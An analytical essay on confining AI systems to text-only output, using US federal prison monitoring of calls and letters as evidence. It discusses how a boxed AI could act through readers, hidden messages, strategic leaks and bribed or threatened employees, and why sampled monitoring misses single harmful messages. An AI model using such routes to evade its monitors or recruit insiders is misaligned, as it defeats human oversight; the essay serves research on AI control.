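# Confining an AI system that can act only through text: evidence from prisons

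## What it means to confine a system that can only send text

Boxing means confining an AI system so that it can affect the world only through a narrow, supervised channel. In the simplest version, the system runs on a computer with no network connection and can only print text for a few people to read. AI safety researchers took up the idea as a way to handle a system that might be more capable than its makers and might not share their aims. They would keep it confined, ask it questions and use its answers. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats boxing, containment and confinement as synonyms.

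A box usually comes with output monitoring, in which people or software read what the system produces to stop or detect harmful messages. They can hold back a message if they read it before delivery, but can only respond if they read it later in a log. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) describes the whole arrangement as a set of rules about whom the system may talk to and through what media, and mechanisms to enforce them. On this account, the rules should be stricter the more capable the developers think the system is. Above some level of capability, an untrusted system should not hold two-way conversations, and above a higher level even its log files should be handled with great care.

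Prisons have long confined people in a similar way. Prisoners may write letters, make telephone calls and receive visitors, and staff may read or listen to most of these communications. Some prisoners have still continued to run criminal organisations. This is an example of outside direction, in which a confined person or system gets others outside to act on its behalf.

One reason to look at prisons is that there is little other evidence about boxing an AI. LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, divides the problem into keeping the system from interacting with the world and keeping it from persuading its guards to let it out. Informal role-plays, in which one person plays the AI and another the guard, provide some evidence about the second. Most of the rest is theory, and most of it is pessimistic. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports a general view among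 researchers that confinement cannot last, and quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, for whom a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". It also cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. That theorem covers arbitrary programs, so it settles little about whether a particular box would hold a particular system. Engineering work also came late. *Guillotine* (2025), a scheme for isolating malicious models, was, as far as its designers knew, the first to work out in detail what confinement would require of the underlying computer system.

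### How text becomes action

Text has to pass through something else before it changes anything. A reader can act on it, software can execute it, or an accomplice can find a message in it that the monitor missed.

The most familiar case concerns the person who reads the system's text. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a system that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, through whom its makers hope to obtain new technology. To build anything that humans could not have built alone, Alice will almost certainly have to take many steps that she does not fully understand, and the system can then act through her even if she is not gullible. The makers could prevent this by burying the computers in concrete, but the system would then be useless as well as safe. The argument seems right for work that nobody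 can check. It is weaker when a reader can test an answer before using it, as anyone can test the solution of an equation by substituting it back in.

Text can do harm more directly when it goes to software instead of a person. If a program runs the system's output as code, the output takes effect before anyone has judged it, and a monitor who reads the log the next morning is too late to stop it. This can happen without anyone intending it. *The AGI Containment Problem* gives the example of a system that outputs images, where a picture might exploit a flaw in the software that displays it. Prisons have almost nothing like this, because a prisoner's letter can't unlock a door unless a person acts on it.

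Steganography hides a message inside an innocent-looking one, so that an accomplice who knows how to look can find it but other readers do not know it is there. Its textbook problem concerns two prisoners who plot an escape in letters that their warden reads. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described a related problem in computer security, which Schroeder de Witt (2026) sets out and extends in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*. Lampson imagined a customer who gives private data to a service program. The program's owner must receive a copy of the bill but must not learn the data. If the program writes the bill, it can hide some of the data in the exact amount. Lampson advised finding and closing every such leak, or making it as small as possible where closing it would spoil the service.

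Schroeder de Witt adds that a small leak does not guarantee small harm when both sender and receiver are strategic, meaning that they can reason about what is worth sending. Unlike a simple program, a strategic sender has a reason to leak the most damaging fact in a file first. If the receiver already knows which fact matters, the message need carry only that fact's value, which can be a single bit, such as a yes or a no. A limit on leakage therefore supports a conclusion about harm only if the sender is not strategic, the two parties lack the shared knowledge to settle on a damaging fact, or the channel carries less than that fact requires.

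Crime leaders meet neither of the first two conditions. A leader and a lieutenant who have worked together for twenty years share names, debts and grudges, and if the lieutenant already knows whom the leader wants dead, the leader can give the order in one word. The comparison with AI is less certain here. Copies of one model would share much, while a model and a stranger on the internet would share only general knowledge. Schroeder de Witt thinks, however, that general knowledge already gives strategic parties something to coordinate on.

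### The prison counterparts and the three kinds of channel

| In a prison | In a boxed AI system |
|---|---|
| The prisoner | The AI model |
| The warden, and staff who read mail and listen to calls | The developer, and the people or software that read the output |
| Mail and telephone calls | Text that the system sends to its users |
| The lawyer | A user whose exchanges the developer has agreed not to read |
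| The guard | An employee, or a monitoring program, with the power to pass a message on or widen access |
| The smuggled phone | A network connection that nobody authorised |
| The outside gang | People, other AI systems or copies of the model that act on its messages |

The routes in the left-hand column differ in whether the authorities allow them and may inspect the messages they carry. A permitted channel is a route that the authorities allow and can inspect, such as mail or recorded calls. A protected channel is a route that they allow but whose messages they may not read or listen to, such as talks with a lawyer. An illicit channel is a route that they do not allow, such as a smuggled phone. One piece of equipment can serve as more than one kind of channel. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reported in *Criminal Calls* (1999) that United States federal prisons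 in the 1990s recorded all inmate calls except those that inmates had arranged in advance with their attorneys. The same telephone was a protected channel during those prearranged calls and a permitted channel the rest of the time.

Permitted, protected and illicit channels fail in different ways. A permitted channel fails when nobody reads the message, or when somebody reads it and misses the meaning. More readers, or better ones, might help with that, but not with a protected channel, where the weak point is the person at the other end, or with an illicit one, which the authorities must first find. Both of these often depend on an insider, someone with trusted access, such as a guard or lawyer, who can carry messages past the controls.

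Prisons let prisoners communicate with people outside because the contact serves a purpose, even though sealing prisoners in would stop most outside direction. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the Federal Bureau of Prisons holds that telephone access maintains family and community ties, which eases a prisoner's return to society and reduces reoffending. Prisoners also have access to mail, and the office's report *The Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Monitoring of Mail for High-Risk Inmates* (2006) reviewed how well the bureau kept terrorists and other high-risk inmates from misusing it. The developer of a boxed AI faces the same tradeoff, but keeps the channel open because the system's answers are the product, rather than for the benefit of the prisoner and the public. Closing the channel would defeat the system's purpose, and the commercial pressure to widen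 it has no close parallel in a prison.

The gang is the loosest match in the table. A crime leader arrives in prison with an organisation that already obeys him, and often with money to pay for help. A newly built AI system has neither, so it would have to win over strangers or reach other AI systems before it had anyone to direct. However, a developer can run many copies of a model at once, whereas a prisoner is a single person held in one place.

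### Earlier uses of the comparison

In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge compared boxing an AI to house arrest. He asked readers to imagine being confined at home and having limited contact with masters who thought a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that such a captive would in time come up with advice that happened to set him free. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) is a paper on the danger of opening messages from extraterrestrials. Its section "There is no perfect prison" describes an imprisoned AI that talks at night with a guard whose daughter has cancer. The paper assumes that somebody must talk to the system, since otherwise there would be no point in running it.

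*The El Chapo model of AI containment* (2023), a short essay by Chris Said, uses real prisoners to answer the common question of how software inside a computer could do much damage. Lucky Luciano controlled New York Harbor from his cell, and Vincent Basciano ordered killings from behind bars. Joaquín Guzmán, the Mexican drug lord known as El Chapo, led the Sinaloa cartel through surrogates, bribed nearly everyone in his prison and ordered the murder of a guard who stood in his way. Said then borrows a scenario from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, in which companies let AI systems manage their money, their strategy and eventually their physical security. A system that pursued a higher share price in a way nobody intended might need an employee's help to copy itself. It could bribe or threaten one, then use that employee to recruit others.

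Said does not put a probability on this. He calls El Chapo an "existence proof", and in the second half of the essay he argues that AI systems are held less securely than El Chapo was, in three ways. El Chapo could talk with only a few outsiders, while anyone on the internet can start a conversation with an AI. Prisoners could not read the internet, while AI systems have read nearly all of it and can still search it. And there was only one El Chapo, while anybody can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. Said wants, at a minimum, extremely limited access to any powerful and possibly misaligned AI, and no publication of its weights. He ends by challenging readers to justify confidence that weaker security than El Chapo's would be enough.

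Said's existence proof shows that walls and restricted contact do not by themselves stop a prisoner from directing people outside. It is less clear how much more it shows. Guzmán had a brother to run the business and associates who brought in suitcases of cash for bribes, so his Mexican prison mainly tested whether guards would take money. His case is weak evidence about whether a careful reader could have stopped his letters. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, a later post on LessWrong, briefly uses Guzmán against boxing as an example of what exceptional ability can do. The objection is stronger there, because money and loyal relatives may explain more of his case than ability does. Said also cites the maximum-security prison in Colorado that was holding Guzmán when he wrote the essay as the standard that AI security ought to meet. The two prisons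 apparently had different results with the same man, which suggests that the details of confinement matter a good deal.

### Text-only confinement as a choice

Most AI systems in late 2026 act through tools. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues distinguish chatbots, which reply to a user's questions, from agents, which carry out tasks of many steps by opening files, running commands and using other software. They found that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, though adoption outside the company was uneven. *How are AI Agents used?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 177,436 agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Over those 16 months, the share of downloads going to tools that take action, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 24% to 65%. Agents can now send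 email, browse the web, run code and make payments. People supervise some agents more closely than others, and *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of 30 prominent agents, puts chat agents at autonomy levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5.

Traffic figures give some support to the same conclusion. OpenRouter is a gateway through which customers reach many companies' models, and it measures use in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Agents accounted for 76% of its tokens in October 2026, up from 8% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) reports that agents used about seven times as many tokens as human users in the last week of September. But an agent resends its whole history at every step, and only about 1% of agents' tokens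 were the model's own output and reasoning, compared with about 12% for people in a chat window. Seven times 1% is less than 12%, so on this one gateway the models were probably still writing more for people than for agents.

To get a text-only system, a developer has to switch off the tools and accept a less useful product, as proponents of oracles (systems that only answer questions) have recommended. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* calls the idea "quaint" for this reason. The evidence from prisons may still apply to agents, because an agent's command to a tool is itself a message that somebody can read before software carries it out, though with much less time to read it.

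### How to read the prison record

Prison authorities often do not discover for themselves that inmates are directing crimes outside. For *Criminal Calls*, the inspectors asked the Drug Enforcement Administration about federal inmates who had used prison telephones for crime. Eleven of 21 offices answered, reporting 12 cases, none of which the Bureau of Prisons had detected. It is even harder to tell when controls succeed, because there is no record of orders either when the controls stop a leader from sending them or when he sends them by a route that nobody suspects.

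Agencies seldom keep the statistics that might help with this problem. The bureau kept no count of cases in which inmates were accused of using prison telephones to commit crimes, so the inspectors sent questionnaires to all 94 federal prosecutors' offices. From the 72 replies, they counted 117 recent prosecutions, 11 of them for murder or attempted murder. The offices did not index cases by whether the crime took place in prison or involved a telephone, so the answers relied largely on respondents' memories. Sixteen field offices of the Federal Bureau of Investigation reported 44 investigations involving inmates but were not certain whether prison telephones had been used. The inspectors thought that figure was probably an undercount. These numbers are old and cover one country's federal system. They are good evidence that the problem was real, but they can't be used to calculate a rate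 because nobody knows how many inmates tried.

Agencies mostly count their own activity. The bureau's staff listened to about 3.5% of inmates' calls. This is a screening rate, the share of messages that someone or something reads or hears. Calls heard and phones seized measure effort, which can change independently of the outcome, the crimes that inmates direct outside. A prison that doubles its seizures may have searched harder, or may have twice as many phones. A prison that listens to every call may still miss an order in a language that its monitors don't speak. None of the nine institutions that the inspectors visited had monitoring staff fluent in French, Russian, Chinese or Arabic.

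The famous cases are also biased towards failures, because they reach the public through prosecutions, journalism and official inquiries, which all start from one. A collection of them will therefore make confinement look less effective than it is for the ordinary prisoner, and will over-represent the methods that investigators managed to uncover. A single case can still show in detail how a message got out and who carried it. To judge whether a control worked, we would want to compare the number of crimes traced to the same prisoners before and after it was introduced, with investigators looking equally hard in both periods.

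## Recorded telephone calls in United States federal prisons in the 1990s

In the 1990s, prisoners in United States federal prisons made about 200,000 telephone calls a day. Bureau of Prisons staff listened to about 3.5% of them, or roughly 7,000 a day. In the 1970s, a prisoner could make only one call every three months, and staff placed it. By 1999, when the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General published *Criminal Calls*, most prisoners could make as many calls as they could pay for, or as many collect calls as people outside would accept.

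The 117 prosecutions that the inspectors gathered from federal prosecutors are most useful as evidence about detection. The survey chapter of the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *OIG Review of Inmate Telephone Abuse* traces how 104 of the cases came to light. Prison staff discovered 28, of which 22 were attempts to bring drugs into a prison and six were of other kinds. (The review's summary counts 11 prosecutions for murder or attempted murder and this chapter counts nine, so the figure is approximate.) Two FBI agents who had investigated crime at Lewisburg, a high-security prison in Pennsylvania, knew of no significant case that had started with the prison's monitoring. Their cases had usually started with an informant.

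The inspectors' visits to nine prisons help to explain this. None of the nine had a telephone monitor on duty in the evening, when prisoners made the most calls. No monitor had formal training in recognising coded talk, and most rotated out of the job after about 18 months, around the time they had learned to recognise it. At the Atlanta penitentiary, officers were expected to file 135 reports on calls every 24 hours but filed between zero and 16, some of which consisted only of a note such as "call in Spanish". Five of the nine telephones they used for listening did not work, and Atlanta's own monitor believed that officers were breaking them to avoid the task. Leavenworth did much better. It had a permanent monitor who knew the prisoners, had the system alert her when particular prisoners made a call, and checked her reports against the visitor records.

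The bureau disputed that the problem was widespread, arguing that a hundred or so prosecutions was tiny compared with the number of prisoners in its custody. In his Senate testimony for the inspector general, *Use of Prison Telephones by Federal Inmates to Commit Crime*, Fine (2000) replied that few cases had come to light largely because the bureau hardly listened to calls and kept no statistics. That seems to be the right explanation for the low count. The closest thing to an estimate of how many calls were criminal came from Lorton, a prison outside the federal system. A private company checked the roughly 1,600 numbers that prisoners there called most often and found 31% of them in an FBI database. The database held numbers that belonged to suspects or that suspects had called, so it must have included many innocent people.

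### The cost of hearing every call

In September 1996 a group of Bureau of Prisons (BOP) officials decided to monitor calls intensively for a week at Allenwood, a complex of four federal prisons in Pennsylvania. The complex's 7,163 prisoners made an average of 7,500 calls a day, according to the inspector general's *Recent BOP Corrective Efforts*. The officials projected that ten monitors at each prison could cover about 15% of these calls, with every monitor hearing 28 to 30 in an eight-hour shift.

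Forty monitors at that pace hear 1,120 to 1,200 calls, which is indeed 15% or 16% of 7,500. The pace allows 16 or 17 minutes for each call, enough to hear a 15-minute call to the end and do little else. To hear every call, Allenwood would have needed 250 to 268 monitors on duty each day, or one for every 27 to 29 prisoners. If each monitor worked five days a week, the prison would have had to employ 350 to 375, not counting cover for holidays and illness. The whole federal system, with 200,000 calls a day, would have needed roughly 6,700 to 7,100 monitors on duty and 9,300 to 10,000 on staff, many of them fluent in a second language.

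A working group requested by the Attorney General, with members from the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, concluded that listening to every call would not be cost-effective. It relied partly on the Bureau of Prisons' assertion that few calls involved crime, though the bureau had never studied the question. The FBI and the DEA also said they lacked the people to decipher prisoners' coded conversations, even with unlimited access to the recordings. They thought the records of who had called whom were more valuable.

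The inspectors proposed reducing the number of calls instead. The inspector general's *Analysis* backed a monthly cap on telephone minutes, and a group of wardens had already suggested 300. Nearly three quarters of prisoners at the nine prisons used less than that, so a 300-minute cap would have restricted the heaviest callers. Halving the number of calls would double the share that the same staff could screen. But the wardens worried that prisoners would move their business to visits, letters or corrupt staff. Two senior bureau officials also told the inspectors that telephone limits alone would not stop a prisoner from running a criminal enterprise.

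### Rayful Edmond

Rayful Edmond III had run a cocaine business in Washington, D.C., that prosecutors linked to 30 homicides. He arrived at Lewisburg on 27 September 1990 to serve life without parole. The inspector general's *OIG Case Studies of Inmate Telephone Abuse* describes how the prison handled his calls. On 21 October, a monitor reported hearing him discuss what seemed to be drug deals. Edmond was already on the prison's "hot list" of inmates who deserved special attention. The lieutenant who received the report remembered consulting the local FBI agent, Richard Rodgers, who advised him to keep a close watch. Monitors filed two more reports of suspicious calls by the following January. Nobody disciplined Edmond or restricted his calls, and the inspectors found no sign that the Bureau of Prisons gave the FBI anything further.

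In August 1991 an informant inside Lewisburg told the FBI that Edmond was dealing cocaine. Agents tapped the telephones in his cellblock for six months in 1992 and learned that he was buying from Colombian suppliers he had met in the prison. That November, federal prosecutors wrote to the warden that Edmond spent two or more hours a day on the telephone arranging drug deals. The bureau still took no action on his calls. He carried on until 1994, when another informant's tip led to an undercover operation and he agreed to cooperate.

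Edmond told the inspectors that the recording had not worried him. He assumed that staff would play back his calls only if something else had made them suspicious, and he expected a light punishment if they did. He also thought that guards in rural prisons would not understand what they heard. He said the details of a deal might take ten seconds of a two-hour conversation.

An early and correct report about Edmond led nowhere. Rodgers pointed out that Lewisburg's prisoners made more than 80,000 calls a month, and said that the FBI would not generally open an investigation because of one suspicious call. According to *Analysis*, monitors and security staff told the inspectors that between 30% and 90% of calls had something suspicious about them. At the national screening rate, staff would have heard about 2,800 of Lewisburg's calls each month. If only 30% of those sounded suspicious and staff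 reported them all, one prison would have produced 840 reports a month, and an agent would have learned little from one more. The bureau argued that it had done its duty by telling the FBI. The inspectors disagreed, and they seem to have been right, because the prison knew who Edmond was and could have listened to all of his calls from then on.

### Anthony Jones

Anthony Jones, a drug dealer from Baltimore, entered Allenwood's low-security prison in December 1996 with a 37-month sentence for illegally possessing a gun, while a grand jury was still investigating his drug business. His file included a prosecutor's warning that he was "very violent, and will be indicted for homicide". On 21 February 1997, according to the inspector general's *Anthony Jones*, he used a recorded prison telephone to order the murder of his stepbrother, John Jones, whom he suspected of testifying against him. He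 gave the order in a private street language, then gave a similar one in plain English in a later recorded conversation. A gunman killed John Jones on 26 February. Anthony Jones had also ordered the murder of a second suspected witness, who survived several gunshot wounds.

The recordings helped investigators, who began to subpoena them within two weeks of the killing. In March a Baltimore police officer told the prison what Jones had used its telephones for, and in May a prosecutor sent the warden the indictment and asked for "appropriate action". Staff requested Jones's transfer nearly three months later and did not charge him with breaking any prison rule.

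A jury convicted Jones of the murder in May 1998, and the *Baltimore Sun* reported the verdict on its front page. In June, marshals took him to Allenwood's medium-security prison, where the staff responsible for him did not know about the conviction and thought he would be released in a couple of months. They gave him full telephone privileges, which he lost in July after the inspectors had asked about him. His lawyer told CBS News that Jones had made the call from a low-security institution "without any serious control over his movements or communications".

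### The chance of catching a caller

Let *p* be the screening rate, *r* the chance that a listener who hears a criminal call recognises it, and *n* the number of criminal calls that a prisoner makes. The chance of catching any one of those calls is *pr*, so the chance of missing it is 1 − *pr*. If the calls are independent of one another, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − *pr*)^*n*, and the chance of catching the prisoner at least once is

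1 − (1 − *pr*)^*n*.

Nobody has measured *r*, so the table uses two guesses, one for a listener who recognises half of the criminal calls and one for a listener who recognises a tenth.

| Screening rate | Criminal calls that a listener recognises | Chance of catching one order to kill | Chance of catching at least one of fifty drug calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (federal prisons in the 1990s) | Half | 1.8% | 59% |
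| 3.5% | A tenth | 0.35% | 16% |
| 15% (40 monitors at Allenwood) | Half | 7.5% | 98% |
| 15% | A tenth | 1.5% | 53% |
| 100% | Half | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 100% | A tenth | 10% | 99.5% |

Sampling suits repeated conduct because every further call gives the monitors another chance to catch it. Missing the first thirty drug calls matters little, since the thirty-first can still lead them to the business in time to shut it down. An order to kill may come only once, and the monitors have to hear it, understand it and warn somebody before the killer acts. Similarly, a developer who reads a random sample of an AI system's output is more likely to catch repeated misconduct than a single harmful message.

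The two cases fit the formula reasonably well. Edmond told the inspectors that he had arranged 50 or 60 drug deliveries into Lewisburg and that a delivery typically took 10 to 15 calls. That makes at least 500 calls, which gives an 83% chance of catching him even if a listener recognises only a tenth of them. Monitors caught him within a month. Jones gave his order in two recorded conversations, so random sampling had about a 7% chance of catching him even if any listener would have understood both. The cases illustrate the formula but don't test it, because there are only two and the inspectors chose them for their notoriety.

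Assuming that each call has an independent chance of being screened overstates the monitors' chance of catching at least one of several calls. At a prison where nobody listened in the evening, no evening call would be caught live, even if an inmate made fifty. Staff could still play back the recordings, but they rarely did.

Monitors who know whose calls matter can do much better than by sampling calls at random. At Marion, then one of the bureau's most secure prisons, staff listened live to every call. One prisoner there, who had conspired to murder a federal judge, had six 15-minute calling periods a month. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that in November 1998 the bureau had 322 of its 122,000 prisoners on a list for telephone abuse. At the average of 1.4 calls a day each, those prisoners would have made about 450 calls a day, which 15 or 16 monitors could have heard. Even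 at ten calls a day each, about 110 monitors would have been enough, though they would have been spread across many prisons. But staff at Allenwood never put Jones on the list, despite the prosecutors' letters, and a prisoner on it could ask another prisoner to call for him.

### When nobody acts on a detection

The chance of stopping a prisoner is the chance of catching him multiplied by the chance that somebody then acts. The bureau did nothing to restrict Edmond's calls for almost four years after the first report. More monitors would have produced more reports, but somebody would still have had to act on them.

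Another prisoner, Oreste Abbamonte, used the telephones at Lewisburg to sell heroin. After his conviction in 1986, the court recommended limits on his calls. The inspectors reviewed his file and found that the bureau had imposed none, and he used the telephones at Leavenworth to arrange a cocaine purchase. In late 1998 he still had 28 people on his list of approved contacts and a prison job that let him call at any hour. Staff at Allenwood thought some of the Colombian trafficker Freddy Aguilera's letters looked suspicious, but mailed them after making copies. They gave the copies to the FBI after his trial, and FBI translators found threats against witnesses and prosecutors.

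The inspectors recommended more monitoring, restrictions on risky prisoners from the start, and quick punishment for those who misused the telephones. The bureau accepted many of the recommendations, including limiting calls, but disagreed that it should monitor a higher percentage of calls. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found in 2006, and again in the audit that The Washington Times (2020) reported, that the bureau was still failing to monitor high-risk prisoners properly.

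### Software that listens to every call

In 1999 the inspectors expected little from software. The bureau's next telephone system could detect three-way calls, in which the person a prisoner has called adds somebody else to the line, but its chief thought the technology worked on about 20% of calls, and then only 80% of the time. Speech recognition looked even less promising. *Analysis* notes that the software's designers had assumed speakers would want the computer to understand them, but prisoners used slang and code to hide their meaning from listeners.

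Prisons now routinely transcribe calls. In 2017, Leo Technologies, a Texas company, began selling Verus, a system that transcribes calls and flags words that may interest staff. The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards* reports that the big prison telephone companies have since made AI monitoring a default part of their service. In May 2026 the Bureau of Prisons gave Leo Technologies a five-year contract worth more than $106 million to transcribe, translate and search prisoners' communications. According to Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract*, the company said that Verus was in use at more than 250 facilities and had processed 4.2 billion minutes. In August 2026, WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* reported that the sheriff's office in New Orleans also planned to use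 AI on calls from its jail.

Processing calls with AI costs far less than paying people to listen. Leo Technologies' *Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR) Contract* offers AI processing to public agencies in Texas at 5 cents a minute, down from a list price of 8 cents, with further discounts above 250 million minutes. At that rate, an eight-hour shift of audio costs $24, a small fraction of a day's pay. Processing Allenwood's 7,500 daily calls would cost $5,625 a day, or about $2 million a year, if every call lasted the full 15 minutes, and would take the place of at least 250 monitors on duty. For the federal system, $106 million over five years comes to about 29 cents a call if the contract covers as many calls as prisoners made in the 1990s.

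Taxpayers often pay for call monitoring. Ohio's legislature set aside $1 million for software to transcribe and analyse all calls from its prisons, and the money comes from the state's general revenue, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *LBO Greenbook*. At the Texas price of five cents a minute, $1 million would cover about thirty 15-minute calls a year for each of Ohio's 45,000 prisoners. That is not many calls per prisoner, and Brian Stewart, who chairs the House Finance Committee, expected the state to try the software at one prison first.

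Prisoners and their families may also pay. In October 2025 the Federal Communications Commission voted to raise its limits on the price of prison calls, including an increase from 6 cents a minute to 11 for state prisons. Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* explains that the new policy also lets telephone companies charge callers for the cost of recording and monitoring their calls. The Texas price for screening one minute of a call is almost half the new limit.

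Error rates are much harder to find than prices. Leo Technologies promises its Texas customers regular reports on the notifications that Verus produces, but its contract page lists no rate of false alarms or missed crimes. The company also claims that Verus can interpret slang and code, which, if true, would resolve the inspectors' main doubt. Vendors' descriptions need to be read with some care. When Leo Technologies launched a tool in July 2026 to identify speakers on calls, Stan (2026), in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*, found that the company's press release and product page described it differently.

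We don't have those rates, so we can only work out what different values would imply. Software that processes every call raises *p* to 1, which greatly increases the chance of catching a single order, from a few percent at most to *r*, the chance of recognising it. Even a simple search for words about killing might have flagged Jones's second conversation, though perhaps not the coded one. But staff still have to check the flagged calls. With 200,000 calls a day, a false alarm rate of 1% would mean checking 2,000 harmless calls daily, and a rate of 3.5% would mean checking 7,000, as many as the bureau's staff heard in the 1990s. The flagged calls would be a better selection than a random sample, and staff can skim a transcript faster than they can listen to a call, but checking them would still take many people.

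### Lawyers' calls and other objections

Calls with lawyers are protected, so a system that records every call has to recognise and exclude them, which telephone companies have often failed to do. Signal Ohio's *Ohio prisons to use AI to listen in on all inmate calls* collects cases involving Securus, one of the largest companies. In New York, investigators found that Securus had inadvertently recorded about 324 privileged calls, out of some 700,000 calls, in late 2020 and early 2021. In four county jails in Maine, it recorded nearly 1,000 privileged calls in about a year, affecting nearly 200 defendants. Securus paid $880,000 to settle a California case, and Securus and the private prison operator CoreCivic paid $5.3 million to settle two in Kansas. A judge dismissed the Maine lawsuit because the plaintiffs had not shown that the company meant to record the calls, and Securus has denied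 recording such calls on purpose.

The New York figure is less than one call in 2,000, but the 700,000 calls included calls to everybody. A defendant needs to know what share of lawyers' calls the system recorded. These recording failures can happen without any AI, but transcription makes each one more serious because anyone with access can then find the conversation with a search. Stewart told Signal Ohio that he "assumed" vendors could screen out lawyers' calls, and that courts would probably refuse to admit them as evidence anyway. Excluding the calls from evidence would not stop a prosecutor from learning the defence's strategy, and Ohio's plan gives every law enforcement agency in the state access to the data.

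Civil liberties groups have wider objections. Stephanie Krent of the Knight First Amendment Institute told Signal Ohio that AI monitoring differs greatly from older monitoring and also covers law-abiding people who merely answer the telephone. Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project said that Securus's software in New York had wrongly flagged Black and other minority prisoners more often than others, though the article gives no figures. Makar (2025), in *The Digital Prison Panopticon*, argues that courts accepted prison surveillance when human capacity limited it, and that their reasoning no longer fits systems that can analyse everything and keep it long after a prisoner's release. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, wants to build voice profiles of detainees from millions of archived calls, and when a prospective contractor asked how long it would keep them,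 the agency answered that it had not specified a period, as Manríquez (2026) reported in November in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees*.

Securus has also trained a model on seven years of recorded calls from Texas prisons. It has been piloting a broader model, which its president says can detect when people are contemplating a crime. Bianca Tylek of the prisoners' rights group Worth Rises complained to reporters that the company charges prisoners for their calls and doesn't pay them for the data it collects.

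Supporters reply that prisons already had the right to listen and that software only lets them do it more cheaply. Leo Technologies claims that its early customers, including Oklahoma's prisons, have investigated more efficiently without hiring more staff. The companies also stress that people make the decisions. Securus passes what its model flags to human agents, who choose whether to act. Correctional News' *LEO Technologies Launches Verus Voice AI Tool to Detect PIN Abuse* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the new voice tool alerts staff to possible violations and they follow up. Human review gives some protection against false alarms if staff have time to check them. But the prison still depends on staff to act on warnings, and they failed to do so with Edmond, when a monitor correctly reported him and the monitor's superiors let him keep calling.

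## Letters from a maximum-security prison to extremists in Spain, 2002 to 2004

Chris Said wanted AI security to meet the standard of ADX Florence in Colorado, the highest-security prison in the United States federal system. Between 2002 and 2004, three of its prisoners, Mohammed Salameh, Mahmud Abouhalima and Nidal Ayyad, wrote about 90 letters to Islamic extremists outside the prison. All three were serving sentences for the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. They sent the letters by ordinary mail, which they were allowed to use.

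The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reported in 2006 that at least 14 letters had passed between the three men and a terrorist cell in Spain. Members of the cell had links to people suspected of bombing commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004. In October 2004, Spain charged Mohamed Achraf with plotting to blow up the National Justice Building in Madrid. He had one of Salameh's letters. One of 17 people arrested in Spain for recruiting suicide operatives had used the letters to recruit. Salameh also wrote to Arabic newspapers praising Osama bin Laden as a hero.

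The inspectors did not report that the letters contained orders for an attack. The letters are evidence of encouragement and recruitment more than of prisoners giving orders to people outside. That probably made them harder to screen, because an order to kill includes a victim and a task, while a recruiter may value a letter mainly for who signed it.

Spanish authorities told the FBI about the correspondence in August 2004, and the American public learned of it from news reports the following March. The prison's investigators had found out that terrorist inmates were writing to extremists in Spanish prisons, but they did not tell the FBI because they did not understand what it might mean. They said the FBI had shown little interest in the 17 international terrorists at ADX before the Spanish authorities contacted it. In 2003, an employee who translated Arabic had warned his warden that Arabic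 communications were not being monitored. He proposed sending all of them to three Arabic-speaking staff but never got a reply.

The Bureau of Prisons also had a rule that might have let staff stop some of the letters by checking the addresses, without reading them. Federal prisoners could write to prisoners elsewhere only if the two were close relatives or involved in the same legal case, and staff approved. The rule's wording appears to cover prisoners in Spain.

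It is unclear how many of the 90 letters anyone at ADX read. According to the inspectors, one employee had translated all communications of the prison's Arabic-speaking terrorists since 2001, on top of his job in education at the penitentiary next door. This account is hard to reconcile with the 2003 warning. Staff may not have read the letters, or may have read them without understanding them. Screening can also fail because the right people are not on the staff's list, or because staff read a message too late to matter. More readers would help with only some of these failures.

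### Special Administrative Measures and Communications Management Units

In March 2005, seven months after the Spanish warning and the same month as the news reports, the Justice Department drafted Special Administrative Measures for the three men. These rules isolate selected prisoners by limiting their contact to a few people and closely supervising it. The Attorney General can approve them to protect classified information, or when there is a substantial risk that a prisoner's communications could lead to death or serious injury. They last up to a year, and the department can renew them indefinitely.

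A prisoner under the measures may write to, telephone and see only immediate family and lawyers, and the measures can also allow conversations with lawyers to be monitored. The FBI, rather than prison staff, usually screens terrorists' communications. It must approve each letter before it is passed on, and it listens to calls live. Calls and visits must be in English unless a translator is listening. Only one adult may visit at a time, and visitors sit behind a barrier.

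The measures also limited how much a prisoner could communicate. By 2018, a terrorist under the measures at ADX could send six pages of mail a week and make two to four 15-minute calls a month, and generally had no email, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Monitoring of Inmate Communications* (2020). An ordinary federal prisoner could make 300 minutes of calls a month. In May 2018 the bureau held 27 terrorists under measures that the FBI had sponsored. If each had made four calls a month, the total would have been 27 hours, which one person could listen to in a working week.

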